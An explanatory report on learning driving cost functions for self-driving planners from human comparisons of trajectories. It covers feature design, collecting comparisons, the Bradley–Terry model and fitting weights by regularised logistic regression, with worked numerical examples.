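# Learning Driving Cost Functions from Comparisons of Trajectories

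## What a driving cost function is and why it is learned from comparisons

A driving cost function is a rule that gives a number to each path a self-driving car could take through a scene, with lower numbers for better paths. The car's planner, the software that decides how the car moves over the next few seconds, generates possible paths, computes the cost of each and drives the one with the lowest cost. The function largely determines how much room the car leaves a cyclist, or how hard it brakes behind a bus. Engineers have traditionally written it by hand, but an algorithm can also learn it from comparisons. A person watches two possible drives through the same scene and picks the better one, and after many such choices the algorithm looks for a cost function that agrees with them.

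### How a planner uses the cost

A trajectory is the car's position in a scene as a function of time, so two different trajectories can follow the same line on the road at different speeds.

Real-time planners commonly sample trajectories (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026, *Waypoints Matter*). They generate many candidates towards target points along the road, discard those that break a physical or safety limit, and select from the rest. In the paper's experiments, the planner generated 4,000 candidates for each request. With evenly spaced target points, only about 400 to 711 of these were valid on average, depending on the spacing.

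Far smaller sets can also work. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called PDM-Closed. It was part of the entry that won a planning competition on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. PDM-Closed finds the centre line of the route and assumes every other road user keeps its present speed and direction. It then creates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions (on the line, or a metre to either side). It simulates four seconds of each, scores them for rule-following, progress and comfort, and drives the best. If the best one would hit something within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

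Some planners keep safety out of the scoring as far as possible. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner tested on the Las Vegas Strip. DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 trajectories, removes any that fail a set of collision checks, and scores the rest. The scoring function then handles the choices that are hard to write down as rules, such as how fast to close a gap or how much clearance is enough.

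Model predictive control (MPC) finds the lowest-cost trajectory over a short horizon by solving an optimisation problem instead of listing candidates. The controller executes only the first step of that trajectory, then solves the problem again from the car's new position. In both designs, the cost function determines which trajectory is chosen.

### Features, weights and context

Most of the work on learning from comparisons builds the cost out of features. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, list those they used at Baidu, among them distance from the lane centre, acceleration, jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes) and distance to the closest obstacle. A weight says how much one feature counts. In a linear cost model the cost of a trajectory $\tau$ is the weighted sum

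$$C(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + w_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(\tau),$$

where each $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of a feature and $w_i$ is its weight.

Context means the facts about a scene that the car's trajectory does not change, such as the type of road, the weather, and whether children are on the pavement. A linear cost model uses the same weights in every context, but a later section covers weights that vary with context.

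Many papers use rewards where this report uses costs. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, $R(\tau) = -C(\tau)$, so minimising the cost maximises the reward. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of three accumulated costs and calls the result a vector of reward features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, start from rewards, with four hand-written features for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding a collision. Readers need to check the sign before comparing weights across such papers.

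The running example is a car approaching an obstacle that blocks part of its lane. The car can slow down and pass wide (trajectory A), or keep most of its speed and pass close (trajectory B). Three features describe each trajectory, and for all three a higher value is worse.

| Feature | Weight | Slow pass A | Quick pass B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harshness | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
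| Lack of clearance | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Cost** | | **1.2** | **1.7** |

The cost of A is 0.8 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, and the cost of B is 0.2 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.7, so the planner drives A. With a weight of 1 on clearance instead of 2, both trajectories would cost 1.1, and the planner could not choose between them by cost. The choice depends on how much a missing half-metre should count against a few lost seconds, which the features alone do not determine.

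### Why tuning the weights by hand is slow

An engineer can set the weights by hand, watch how the car drives, and adjust them. Changing the weights does change how the car drives. *SPACeR* (2025) includes ten variants of one planner, in which the weight on straying from the centre line is 10 in the baseline, 5 in an aggressive variant and 50 in a conservative one. The variants also differ in top speed, so the weights are not the only reason they drive differently.

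Finding good values is harder. Fan and colleagues report that a team needs thousands of driving scenarios or more to draw a conclusion about a single set of parameters. Weights that suit a motorway may fail in a crowded street, and then the team has to tune them again. Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this tuning as painstaking, because improving the driving in one area often makes it worse in another. When features rise and fall together, as acceleration and jerk often do, many different weightings fit the easy scenarios about equally well. Fan and colleagues warn that this can make the tuned planner unstable.

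In MPC, it is especially hard to see how a weight affects behaviour because the controller solves a new optimisation problem at every step. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why calibration takes experience and repeated adjustment. Researchers are still looking for ways to automate this calibration. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a description of the scene and sets each MPC weight to a whole number from 0 to 10. Even three such weights allow 1,331 combinations, which is a lot to test if each one needs thousands of scenarios.

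Hand-written scoring can still work well. PDM-Closed scored 92 and 93 out of 100 on the two closed-loop tests of Dauner and colleagues, in which the planner steers the simulated car. The best learned planner they compared scored 72 and 73. But PDM-Closed's scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own metrics. Its designers had a written definition of good driving, and there is none for what passengers like. PDM-Closed also did much worse on a set of rare situations, where *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports a score of 42%. It was still the best planner tested there, and bad weights are probably not the main cause of the low score. In ten scenarios with a parked car to overtake, it got past only in the easiest, which had no oncoming traffic. Its candidate trajectories never move more than a metre sideways, so it may have had no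 good one to choose, whatever the cost function.

*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) tests the weights more directly by comparing weights learned from driving data with hand-tuned ones. The learned weights gave smaller planning errors and fewer failures in closed-loop driving. However, they partly compensated for differences in the features' scales, so a large weight did not show that human drivers cared more about that feature, and the weights would not suit another planner. These limits apply to learned costs generally.

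### What demonstrations give, and what they miss

Driving data usually consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of a person driving. Inverse reinforcement learning uses them to find a cost function under which the recorded driving looks like a good choice. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses this method. For each recorded moment, the planner generates the candidate trajectories it would have had. The algorithm treats the candidate closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice, and looks for weights that make those choices likely. Weights fitted to 900 samples from ten pairs of drivers predicted choices better than equal weights did, including the choices of pairs left out of the fit.

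Demonstrations are informative. If a driver in effect picks one trajectory out of 50 to 150, the pick can carry up to about 5.6 to 7.2 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of the number of options). Demonstrations are also easy to collect once a car is recording. Phan-Minh and colleagues, for example, trained DriveIRL on about 556 hours of expert driving.

The first problem with demonstrations is that they can't cover every situation. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical car that has learned to merge by watching its owner merge in front of a few ordinary drivers. When it meets an aggressive driver, it copies what it has seen and causes an accident. People shouldn't stage dangerous situations like this on public roads to provide the missing demonstrations. Some manoeuvres are also difficult to perform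 on request. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives aggressive driving as an example, and adds that people also struggle to say how much numerical reward a trajectory deserves.

People also may not want to be driven the way they drive, a problem that more recordings would not solve. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile simulated course. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own. They tended to like the style they *believed* was theirs (a correlation of 0.86),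 but 46% to 67% of them, depending on the task, failed to identify their own style.

The study was small, its participants were young, and its simulator did not move. The difference between participants' own driving style and their preferred style was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the average preference went the other way, towards more aggressive driving. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a car should copy its passenger's own driving by default. Preferences also changed with the task, which is a first reason to doubt that one set of weights suits every scene.

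### What a comparison gives instead

People comparing trajectories judge driving instead of demonstrating it, so they don't need to drive well. The scene can be a simulated near-miss, and a passenger can choose a gentler style than they would ever drive themselves. However, each answer provides little information. Bıyık and colleagues put it at one bit at most, since the answer is either A or B.

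In the running example, a rater who picks A gives evidence for one inequality:

$$0.6\,w_{\text{delay}} < 0.1\,w_{\text{harshness}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{clearance}}.$$

The slow pass has a delay term 0.6 higher, a harshness term 0.1 lower and a clearance term 0.5 lower, and the rater apparently thought the two reductions outweighed the added delay. Many sets of weights are consistent with that judgment, and further comparisons with other trade-offs are needed to narrow them down.

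Taken together, though, comparisons can constrain the weights more tightly than demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for the idealised case in which every answer is correct. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best trajectory above others from the same starting state. Driving comparisons lose part of this advantage because both trajectories in a pair normally start from the same place. El Hasnaouy and colleagues argue that this is necessary because a system that starts in a good state will be preferred to one that starts in a bad state, however well either was controlled. A rater can still rank two mediocre trajectories against each other, which a demonstration of the best one never does.

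The two kinds of data also combine well. Bıyık and colleagues use demonstrations for a rough first estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it. In the simulations of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), the combination came closer to the true reward than demonstrations alone, and in fewer steps than comparisons alone. The argument for comparisons therefore applies where demonstrations are missing or misleading, and a team with good recordings has no reason to discard them.

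### The Bradley–Terry model

Raters are not perfectly consistent, and a method that treated each answer as certain would break at the first slip. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. For costs it reads

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(C(A)-C(B)\big)}.$$

When the costs are equal, the probability that the rater prefers A is 0.5. It rises towards 1 as A's cost falls below B's, reaching 0.73 at a difference of 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.95 at 3. Under this model, raters therefore make mistakes mostly when the two trajectories are nearly equally good. This is a plausible assumption about human raters, but it may not hold.

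For the car and the obstacle, C(A) − C(B) = 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) is about 0.62. A rater with these weights therefore picks A about 62 times in 100, while the planner with the same weights drives A every time. For a rater in a hurry, with weights (2, 1, 1), the costs are 1.9 and 1.3, and the probability of picking A is only 0.35.

The formula uses only the difference in cost, so adding the same amount to both costs doesn't change the predicted probability. Doubling all the weights to (2, 2, 4) raises it from 0.62 to 0.73, but the planner still drives A because the ratios between the weights determine what the car does. The overall size of the weights reflects how consistently raters choose.

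Because the formula predicts preferences from the difference between two separate costs, fitting it to comparisons gives a cost function for a single trajectory, which a planner can minimise. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) note that one could instead train a classifier to take in two trajectories and predict which one is preferred, but this would give the planner nothing to minimise. They use the learned cost function directly in the controller, which they tested on a simulated system of masses and springs, not on a car. Reward models for language models use the same formula, usually with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

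The first steps are to choose features, collect comparisons, and fit one set of weights to the answers. Those weights help to choose more informative pairs to ask about. If a single set of weights cannot explain the choices, the next step is to let the weights depend on context, and then to adapt them to an individual passenger. The last step is to test the weights, first on comparisons held back from the fit and then in driving.

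## Choosing the features and collecting the comparisons

A linear cost can only penalize what its features measure. If raters dislike something that no feature captures, their choices look like noise, and no set of weights will stop the car from doing it. Designers therefore need to choose the features before they collect any comparisons.

### Which features to use

The planner has to compute each feature for every candidate trajectory, and raters have to be able to notice it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) used seven features: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane, and not reversing. None of these measures acceleration or jerk, so a cost built from them cannot directly penalise harsh braking.

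A feature can also measure the wrong thing. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, scores the trained human drivers in those recordings. NAVSIM's lane-keeping score falls from 1 to 0 if the car stays more than half a metre off the lane centre for over two seconds. Its progress score divides the distance driven by the distance PDM-Closed would have covered. The human drivers averaged 0.87 to 0.90 on these two scores, compared with 0.97 or more on the safety scores. In many of the low-scoring scenes, they had moved aside for a stopped vehicle or slowed down for a good reason. A cost function with this lane-keeping feature would penalise moving aside in such scenes, and lowering the feature's weight would also reduce the penalty for careless drifting.

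Raters' choices can reveal that a feature is missing. *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) scored simulated drives on 14 driving rules, and the raters' choices suggested that rules on comfort and on giving way at crosswalks were missing. Katz and colleagues added one feature computed by a small neural network, which they trained on 70 of each person's answers. The added feature raised accuracy on 75 new pairs by 2% to 21% for 14 of 15 participants. The exception was the person whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best.

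Adding features freely is also risky, because some may be distractors, which accompany good behaviour in the data without being the reason people prefer it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied distractors and found that, on three benchmark tasks, learned rewards predicted unseen preferences accurately but produced poor behaviour when an algorithm optimised them, even with plenty of data. In driving, if the trajectory with gentler braking in each pair also keeps right, the fit may assign a lower cost to keeping right, even though raters preferred the trajectory for its braking.

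### Scale and shape

Changing a feature's units does not change what a linear cost can express. Suppose a delay of 0.8 in the running example stands for 8 seconds. Measuring the delay in seconds and using a weight of 0.1 instead of 1 would leave every cost the same. But fitting methods often favour small weights, which puts a feature with small values at a disadvantage because it needs a large weight. Katz and colleagues scaled their hand-written features so that none had an average magnitude above 1 over a trajectory. They also defined every feature so that higher values were better, and allowed no negative weights. With three features, this leaves one of the eight possible sign combinations to search.

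The scale factors must be the same for all pairs. Rescaling each pair by its own largest value would make half a metre of clearance count for more in one scene than in another. Features that add up over time also require trajectories of equal duration, since a longer one accumulates more cost.

The shape of a feature matters as well. Losing half a metre of clearance is more serious at 0.7 metres than at 5, but a weight multiplies both losses equally, so the feature itself has to contain the curve. Katz and colleagues used

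$$-\exp\big[-(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2)\big],$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the sideways and lengthwise distances to the other car. Their lanes are 0.17 units apart, so a car directly alongside in the next lane still incurs about 82% of the full penalty. The formula fixes that ratio before anyone has compared anything, and the weight cannot alter it.

### Why both trajectories start from the same state

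Both trajectories in a pair should start with the car at the same position and speed, on the same road and in the same traffic. Otherwise the answer depends mostly on which start was easier. In an extreme case from El Hasnaouy and colleagues, a system already at rest at its target beats even the best possible trajectory from a bad starting point.

Comparing trajectories from different scenes can reveal little about a rater's weights. A drive along an empty street with no delay, a harshness of 0.1 and full clearance is better on all three features than the slow pass A, which costs 1.2. The careful rater and the rater in a hurry both choose the empty street, so the answer does little to tell their weights apart. When both trajectories come from the same scene, the rater's opinion of the scene cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The planner also ranks only trajectories that start from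 the car's present state.

The trajectories in a comparison do not have to start from the same state. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did not assume that the system could be reset to a chosen state, so its clips generally began in different ones. The paper acknowledges that this makes people's answers harder to interpret, but the method still learned from them. A driving planner generates many trajectories from one state anyway, so there is little reason to compare trajectories that start from different states.

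Keeping the traffic the same can make raters judge a manoeuvre more harshly than it deserves. In *The Reasonable Crowd* and in the simulator of Katz and colleagues, other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a car that cuts in may hit someone who would have braked in reality.

### Generating the pairs

The planner's own candidate trajectories are a natural source of pairs, because the cost will have to rank them. There are usually too many to show, and most differ very little. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo narrowed down the candidates for a dataset of rare driving situations. A prediction model produced up to 64 trajectories for a critical moment. Software grouped them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then sampled a smaller set, usually fewer than 12, that typically included the leftmost, middle and rightmost. Raters picked three of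 these to score, and at least one had to show appropriate driving.

Another way to generate trajectories is to start from weights. Katz and colleagues found that an algorithm searching only for informative pairs could produce absurd ones, such as a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and a car that left the road and drove backwards. They fixed this by making each trajectory the best one for some plausible set of weights. Basu and colleagues generated their trajectories this way in advance. They sampled 19 plausible reward functions, rejecting, for instance, any that encouraged crashes. They then combined these with 40 environments, each consisting of a road, a starting state and the path of another car, to make a pool of 7,000 queries. Nineteen rewards make 171 pairs, or 6,840 over 40 environments, so the pool probably contains nearly every combination.

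Realistic pairs can still be useless if the features never conflict. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories as bird's-eye-view videos. A rule that put safety first and closeness to the destination second matched 124 of the 146 answers. Reversing the two priorities also matched 124, because the safer trajectory in a pair never ended further from the destination. The answers therefore can't be used to estimate how much progress people would give up for safety. The features do conflict in the running example, where A takes longer and B leaves less clearance.

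A model can learn a shortcut if the same side of a conflict between features always wins. Song and colleagues first paired human drivers who left the lane centre with slower alternatives that kept to it. Raters would mostly prefer the human, so a model could learn always to choose the car that left the lane centre. They added mirror pairs in which the human kept to the lane centre and the alternative did not. This removed the shortcut, but the human trajectory still won 608 of the 663 test pairs of this kind (92%). If human driving looks smoother than the alternatives, a model could learn to recognise human driving instead of judging the manoeuvre.

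### What raters see, and what they cannot judge

The clip has to include the decision on which the trajectories differ. Waymo's raters first watched the whole scene, then marked the earliest moment when the critical event was visible on camera. Their tool showed the candidate trajectories with the map, the camera images and the recorded movements of other road users. Raters could step through time to see how each trajectory would interact with those road users.

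*ReactDrive* (2026), which compares systems that generate driving video, used a simple protocol for displaying the videos. It hid which system had made each one and randomised the left and right positions. Raters answered separate questions about visual quality, whether the car followed the requested action, how other road users reacted and which video they preferred overall. With only a single question, raters could have mistaken attractive rendering for good driving.

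Even a fair display can hide important details. In the survey by Pohl and colleagues, all 21 people rejected a trajectory that hit a car and 20 rejected one that hit a pedestrian, but 7 of 20 chose one that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified drawing. Fitting a cost function to those answers as given would lower the cost of hitting cyclists. The renderings in *The Reasonable Crowd* also did not always make clear whether a collision had occurred.

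Comfort and speed are hard to judge from video. *The Reasonable Crowd* reports this for simulated drives, and Song and colleagues left one comfort score out of their analysis for the same reason. If raters cannot perceive harshness, their choices do not depend on it, and the fit gives it a weight near zero. Suppose the learned weights in the running example are (1, 0, 2), and the planner finds a version of A that brakes hard, with a delay of 0.7 and a harshness of 0.9. The learned cost is 0.9 for this version and 1.0 for A, so the car brakes hard. With the true weights, the costs are 1.8 and 1.2, so A is better. A comfort weight must be learned from the answers of people in a moving vehicle or set by other means. A later section describes labels taken from a passenger's emotions.

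### What kind of answer to ask for

A forced choice between A and B is quick, but people answer inconsistently when they hardly prefer one to the other. Offering "about equal" as an answer spares them a meaningless choice. In the running example, that answer also implies that $0.6\,w_{\text{delay}}$ is close to $0.1\,w_{\text{harshness}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{clearance}}$, whereas choosing A or B only shows which side is larger.

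Teams often discard such answers. Song and colleagues dropped pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, and *DriveJudge* (2026) removed more from their validation set, keeping 862. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) converted ratings into comparisons and discarded ties. Discarding these answers makes sense for a test set that needs right answers, but in fitting it removes the pairs closest to the boundary and makes raters look more consistent than they are.

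A slider can record how strong a preference is. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) models the slider's position as the difference in reward divided by $\alpha\delta$, up to a maximum of 1. Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $\delta$ at which a person pushes the slider all the way. If $\delta$ is 2, the difference of 0.5 between A and B puts the slider at 0.25 for someone with an $\alpha$ of 1, and at 0.5 for someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Two people with identical preferences can therefore give different answers, so the algorithm has to estimate $\alpha$ for each person. Slider answers worked better than forced choices in a driving simulation, and the results of two user studies with a drink-serving robot also favoured them.

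*Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2025) gives strength another meaning by converting a strength $s$ between 0 and 1 into a Bradley–Terry probability of $(1+s)/2$. A strength of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.75 and a cost difference of 1.1, while a strength of 0.9 becomes 0.95 and a difference of 2.9. The paper compares this method with an earlier one that used only the order of preference, on aerial maps of seven off-road environments. The new method planned paths with less excess cost in five environments and more in the other two. The training strengths came from known, synthetic costs, so the experiment tests planning with accurate strengths, which people may not be able to supply. A person might also set a slider to 0.5 to mean "somewhat better" or "fairly sure", so the instructions have to specify which meaning is intended.

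Scores out of ten can also be converted into comparisons, but they depend on a rubric. Waymo's raters start at 10 and deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A cost function fitted to these scores will partly reflect the rubric's two-to-one weighting.

Basu and colleagues asked for a reason. After each choice, the person named the feature most responsible for it. Their model gives the probability of naming feature $f$ as

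$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w_f\,|\phi_f(A)-\phi_f(B)|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\, w_i\,|\phi_i(A)-\phi_i(B)|\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is higher for people who answer more reliably. In the running example, with $\beta = 1$, the careful rater names clearance with probability 0.48, and the rater in a hurry with probability 0.27. That answer favours the careful weights by a factor of about 1.8, as does choosing A. The model treats the two answers as independent given the weights, so together they favour them by about 3.1.

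In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, the added question brought the estimate closer to the true weights, even with noisy answers. Letting simulated users skip the question when unsure improved the estimate further. In one test, allowing skips raised the probability assigned to the true weights after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. That probability fell to 0.003 when the algorithm also predicted the skips, even though this modeled the user more realistically.

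Ten students with at least a year's driving experience then tried both methods. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the feature question, and the algorithm learned one reward from each set. In ten new environments, the students chose between the two rewards' best trajectories. They picked the one from the feature questions 74% of the time and rated it higher on all four statements about it, including whether they would like to ride in the car. On average, they rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7.

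This is the most direct evidence that reasons help with driving, but the test favoured them somewhat. Twenty queries with reasons collect 40 answers rather than 20, and the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. In a pilot, the estimated reliability of people's choices was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. At a cost difference of 0.5, that means people would pick the better trajectory 94% of the time with the question and 69% without it. The easier pairs may explain part of that gap. The feature question also requires features that people understand, which rules out most learned features.

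### Whom to ask, and how often

Crowd workers provide many opinions but need screening. *The Reasonable Crowd* required workers to have more than 3,000 approved tasks, a 97% approval rating, and over 20,000 miles of reported driving in North America, and to pass a test of easy pairs. Such rules exclude careless workers, but they also exclude passengers who don't drive, even though robotaxis serve them too.

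A single expert is more consistent, but the labels then depend on one person's taste. For *DriveCritic*, one of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs, refining a written guideline along the way. The 4,564 training pairs had no human labels. Song and colleagues assumed that the human trajectory was better in the pairs that traded lane-keeping against progress, and had the language model GPT-5 label the rest. On the test set, the assumption was right for 92% of pairs and GPT-5 for 82%. If the training pairs are similar to the test pairs, about one training label in eight is wrong.

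The number of answers per pair varies widely. *The Reasonable Crowd* has about 24 on average, while *ReactDrive* has about 2.5 for each of 250 possible pairings. In the running example, a careful rater prefers A 62% of the time. The majority of five such raters prefers A about 72% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 90%, so settling a close pair takes many answers. A Bradley–Terry fit can use a split of 15 to 10 directly, without settling which trajectory is better. For learning weights, it is usually better to collect most answers on new pairs and repeat a few pairs to measure noise.

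Pooling raters' answers suits a cost meant to represent a general standard, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, but it can mislead when people want different things. If half the raters are careful and half are in a hurry, about 49% of them will pick A. The pooled fit then gives the two passes nearly equal costs, although neither group considers them nearly equal. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish noise from disagreement, because noisy raters change their answers while divided groups tend to repeat them. The team should record a rater identifier with every answer so that it can separate the groups later. To learn one passenger's style, the team needs to keep that passenger's answers separate from the start and use pooled answers at most as a first guess.

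### Checklist of faults in the data

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Raters favour one side of the screen | With random placement, the left video wins fewer than about 228 or more than about 272 of 500 answers |
| A rater is careless | The rater fails easy pairs and agrees with the others only about half the time |
| The display hides a hazard | Choices of a colliding trajectory cluster on one type of road user or one camera view |
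| Raters cannot perceive a feature | Its weight comes out near zero, and answers don't change when only that feature differs |
| A feature is missing | Raters agree with each other on a pair, but the fitted cost predicts the opposite |
| Features never conflict | Fits to different halves of the data give very different weights but similar accuracy |
| The two starts differ | The starting scene alone predicts the winner |
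| The trajectories are almost identical | Answers split evenly whatever weights the raters have |
| A distractor has gained weight | Accuracy on held-back pairs is high, but the planner's new choices look bad |
| The pool mixes groups with different tastes | Answers split evenly, but each rater repeats the same choice when asked again |
| The team discarded close pairs | On fresh pairs, raters disagree more often than the model predicts |

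## Fitting a linear cost to the comparisons

With a linear cost, fitting weights to comparisons is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. A laptop can do it in seconds. It takes more care to tell which parts of the fitted weights come from the raters' answers and which from the fitting method.

### From comparisons to logistic regression

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks A depends only on $C(B)-C(A)$. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, that difference is

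$$C(B)-C(A) = w\cdot\phi(B)-w\cdot\phi(A) = w\cdot d, \qquad d=\phi(B)-\phi(A),$$

where $w\cdot d$ means multiplying each weight by its feature difference and adding up the results. The probability of picking A becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w\cdot d)}.$$

Each comparison is one row of data with $d$ and an answer $y$, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. In the running example, $d=(-0.6,\,0.1,\,0.5)$. With the careful rater's weights (1, 1, 2), $w\cdot d$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.62, as before.

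Logistic regression normally includes an intercept, a constant added to $w\cdot d$. The team has to leave it out, because two identical trajectories should each win half the time. Most software adds an intercept by default, which can ruin the fit. If the team stores every pair with the preferred trajectory first, every answer is "A", and a large intercept predicts all the answers even with every weight at zero. If A is always the video on the left, though, the team can fit an intercept as a check, since a value well away from zero suggests that raters favour one side of the screen.

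The best weights are those that minimise the loss

$$L(w)=-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum measures how badly the weights predict the answers. An answer with a predicted probability of 0.62 adds 0.47 to it, and an answer with a predicted probability of 0.38 adds 0.97. The last term is the regularisation, a charge for large weights. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

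$$\nabla L(w)=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,d_i+2\lambda w .$$

Each comparison therefore pushes the weights along its own $d$, by an amount proportional to the prediction error.

### One update by hand

Suppose the rater picks A, the step size is 1 and there is no regularisation. The prediction error is 0.62 − 1 = −0.38, and a step against the gradient gives

$$(1,\,1,\,2)+0.38\times(-0.6,\,0.1,\,0.5)\approx(0.77,\,1.04,\,2.19).$$

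The weight on clearance rises and the weight on delay falls. The weight on harshness hardly moves, because the two passes are almost equally harsh. The new $w\cdot d$ is 0.73, so the predicted probability of A rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

Surprising answers change the weights more than expected ones. If the rater had picked B, the error would have been 0.62 instead of −0.38. The weights would have moved further, to about (1.37, 0.94, 1.69), and the probability of A would have dropped to 0.53.

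A full fit repeats such steps over all the comparisons until the gradient is zero. Along any direction $v$, each comparison contributes a curvature of $p(1-p)(v\cdot d)^2$, which is never negative, and the regularisation adds more, so the loss is convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and with $\lambda$ above zero there is exactly one. This guarantee requires fixed features, so it does not cover a fit that also trains a neural network to compute a feature, as Katz and colleagues did.

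### Why the fit needs regularisation

Without regularisation, the weights can grow without limit. If some weights predict every answer correctly, scaling them up always makes the predictions more confident and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Such weights can easily exist with 20 answers and seven features.

Shrinking the weights towards zero causes a different problem when there are few answers. With only the single answer "A" and $\lambda=0.1$, the best weights are about (−0.87, 0.14, 0.72). The weight on delay is negative, so the cost falls as the car gets slower. Ruling out negative weights prevents this, but the weight on delay then becomes zero and the cost ignores delay. It is better to replace the penalty with $\lambda\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$, where $w_0$ is a sensible set of hand-tuned weights. The weights then move away from $w_0$ only when the better fit to the answers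 outweighs the penalty. To choose $\lambda$, the team can try several values and keep the one whose fitted weights best predict comparisons left out of the fit.

### Votes and ties

The same loss can handle split votes and ties. If 15 of 25 raters pick A, the team can enter one row with $y=0.6$ and give it a weight of 25. They can enter an "about equal" answer as $y=0.5$, which pulls $w\cdot d$ towards zero.

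Bıyık and colleagues model ties explicitly, with a parameter $\delta$ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. In terms of costs, their probability of picking A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\delta+C(A)-C(B)\big)},$$

with the same form for B, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With $\delta=1$, the careful rater picks A 38% of the time, B 18% of the time and "about equal" 44% of the time. In a simulation of 100 users with values of $\delta$ between 0 and 2, offering the third answer led to faster learning than forced choices, even when the algorithm did not know $\delta$. The simulated users followed the model exactly, however, and real people may use "about equal" less consistently.

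### What the comparisons cannot determine

A single comparison constrains the weights in only one direction. In the running example, A's features and B's features each add up to 1.1, so adding the same amount to all three weights raises both costs equally. Weights of (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 3) therefore all give A a probability of 0.62. For the same reason, the hand-computed update left the sum of the weights at 4.

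A planner would drive very differently with these three sets of weights. With (0, 0, 1), delay has zero weight, so the car would wait indefinitely to gain a little clearance. To tell the sets apart, the team needs a different kind of pair, such as the slow pass A and a stop-and-wait trajectory with a delay of 2.0, a harshness of 0.2 and full clearance. The probability of preferring A is 0.48 with (0, 0, 1), 0.73 with (1, 1, 2) and 0.89 with (2, 2, 3).

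If a feature has the same value in both trajectories of every pair, its entry in $d$ is always zero, so the answers don't affect its weight. Regularisation then leaves the weight at zero or at its value in $w_0$. A fitted weight of zero can therefore mean that the paired trajectories never differed in that feature, rather than that raters don't care about it. Context such as road type and weather is also the same for both trajectories in a pair, so it can affect the choice only by changing the weights on other features.

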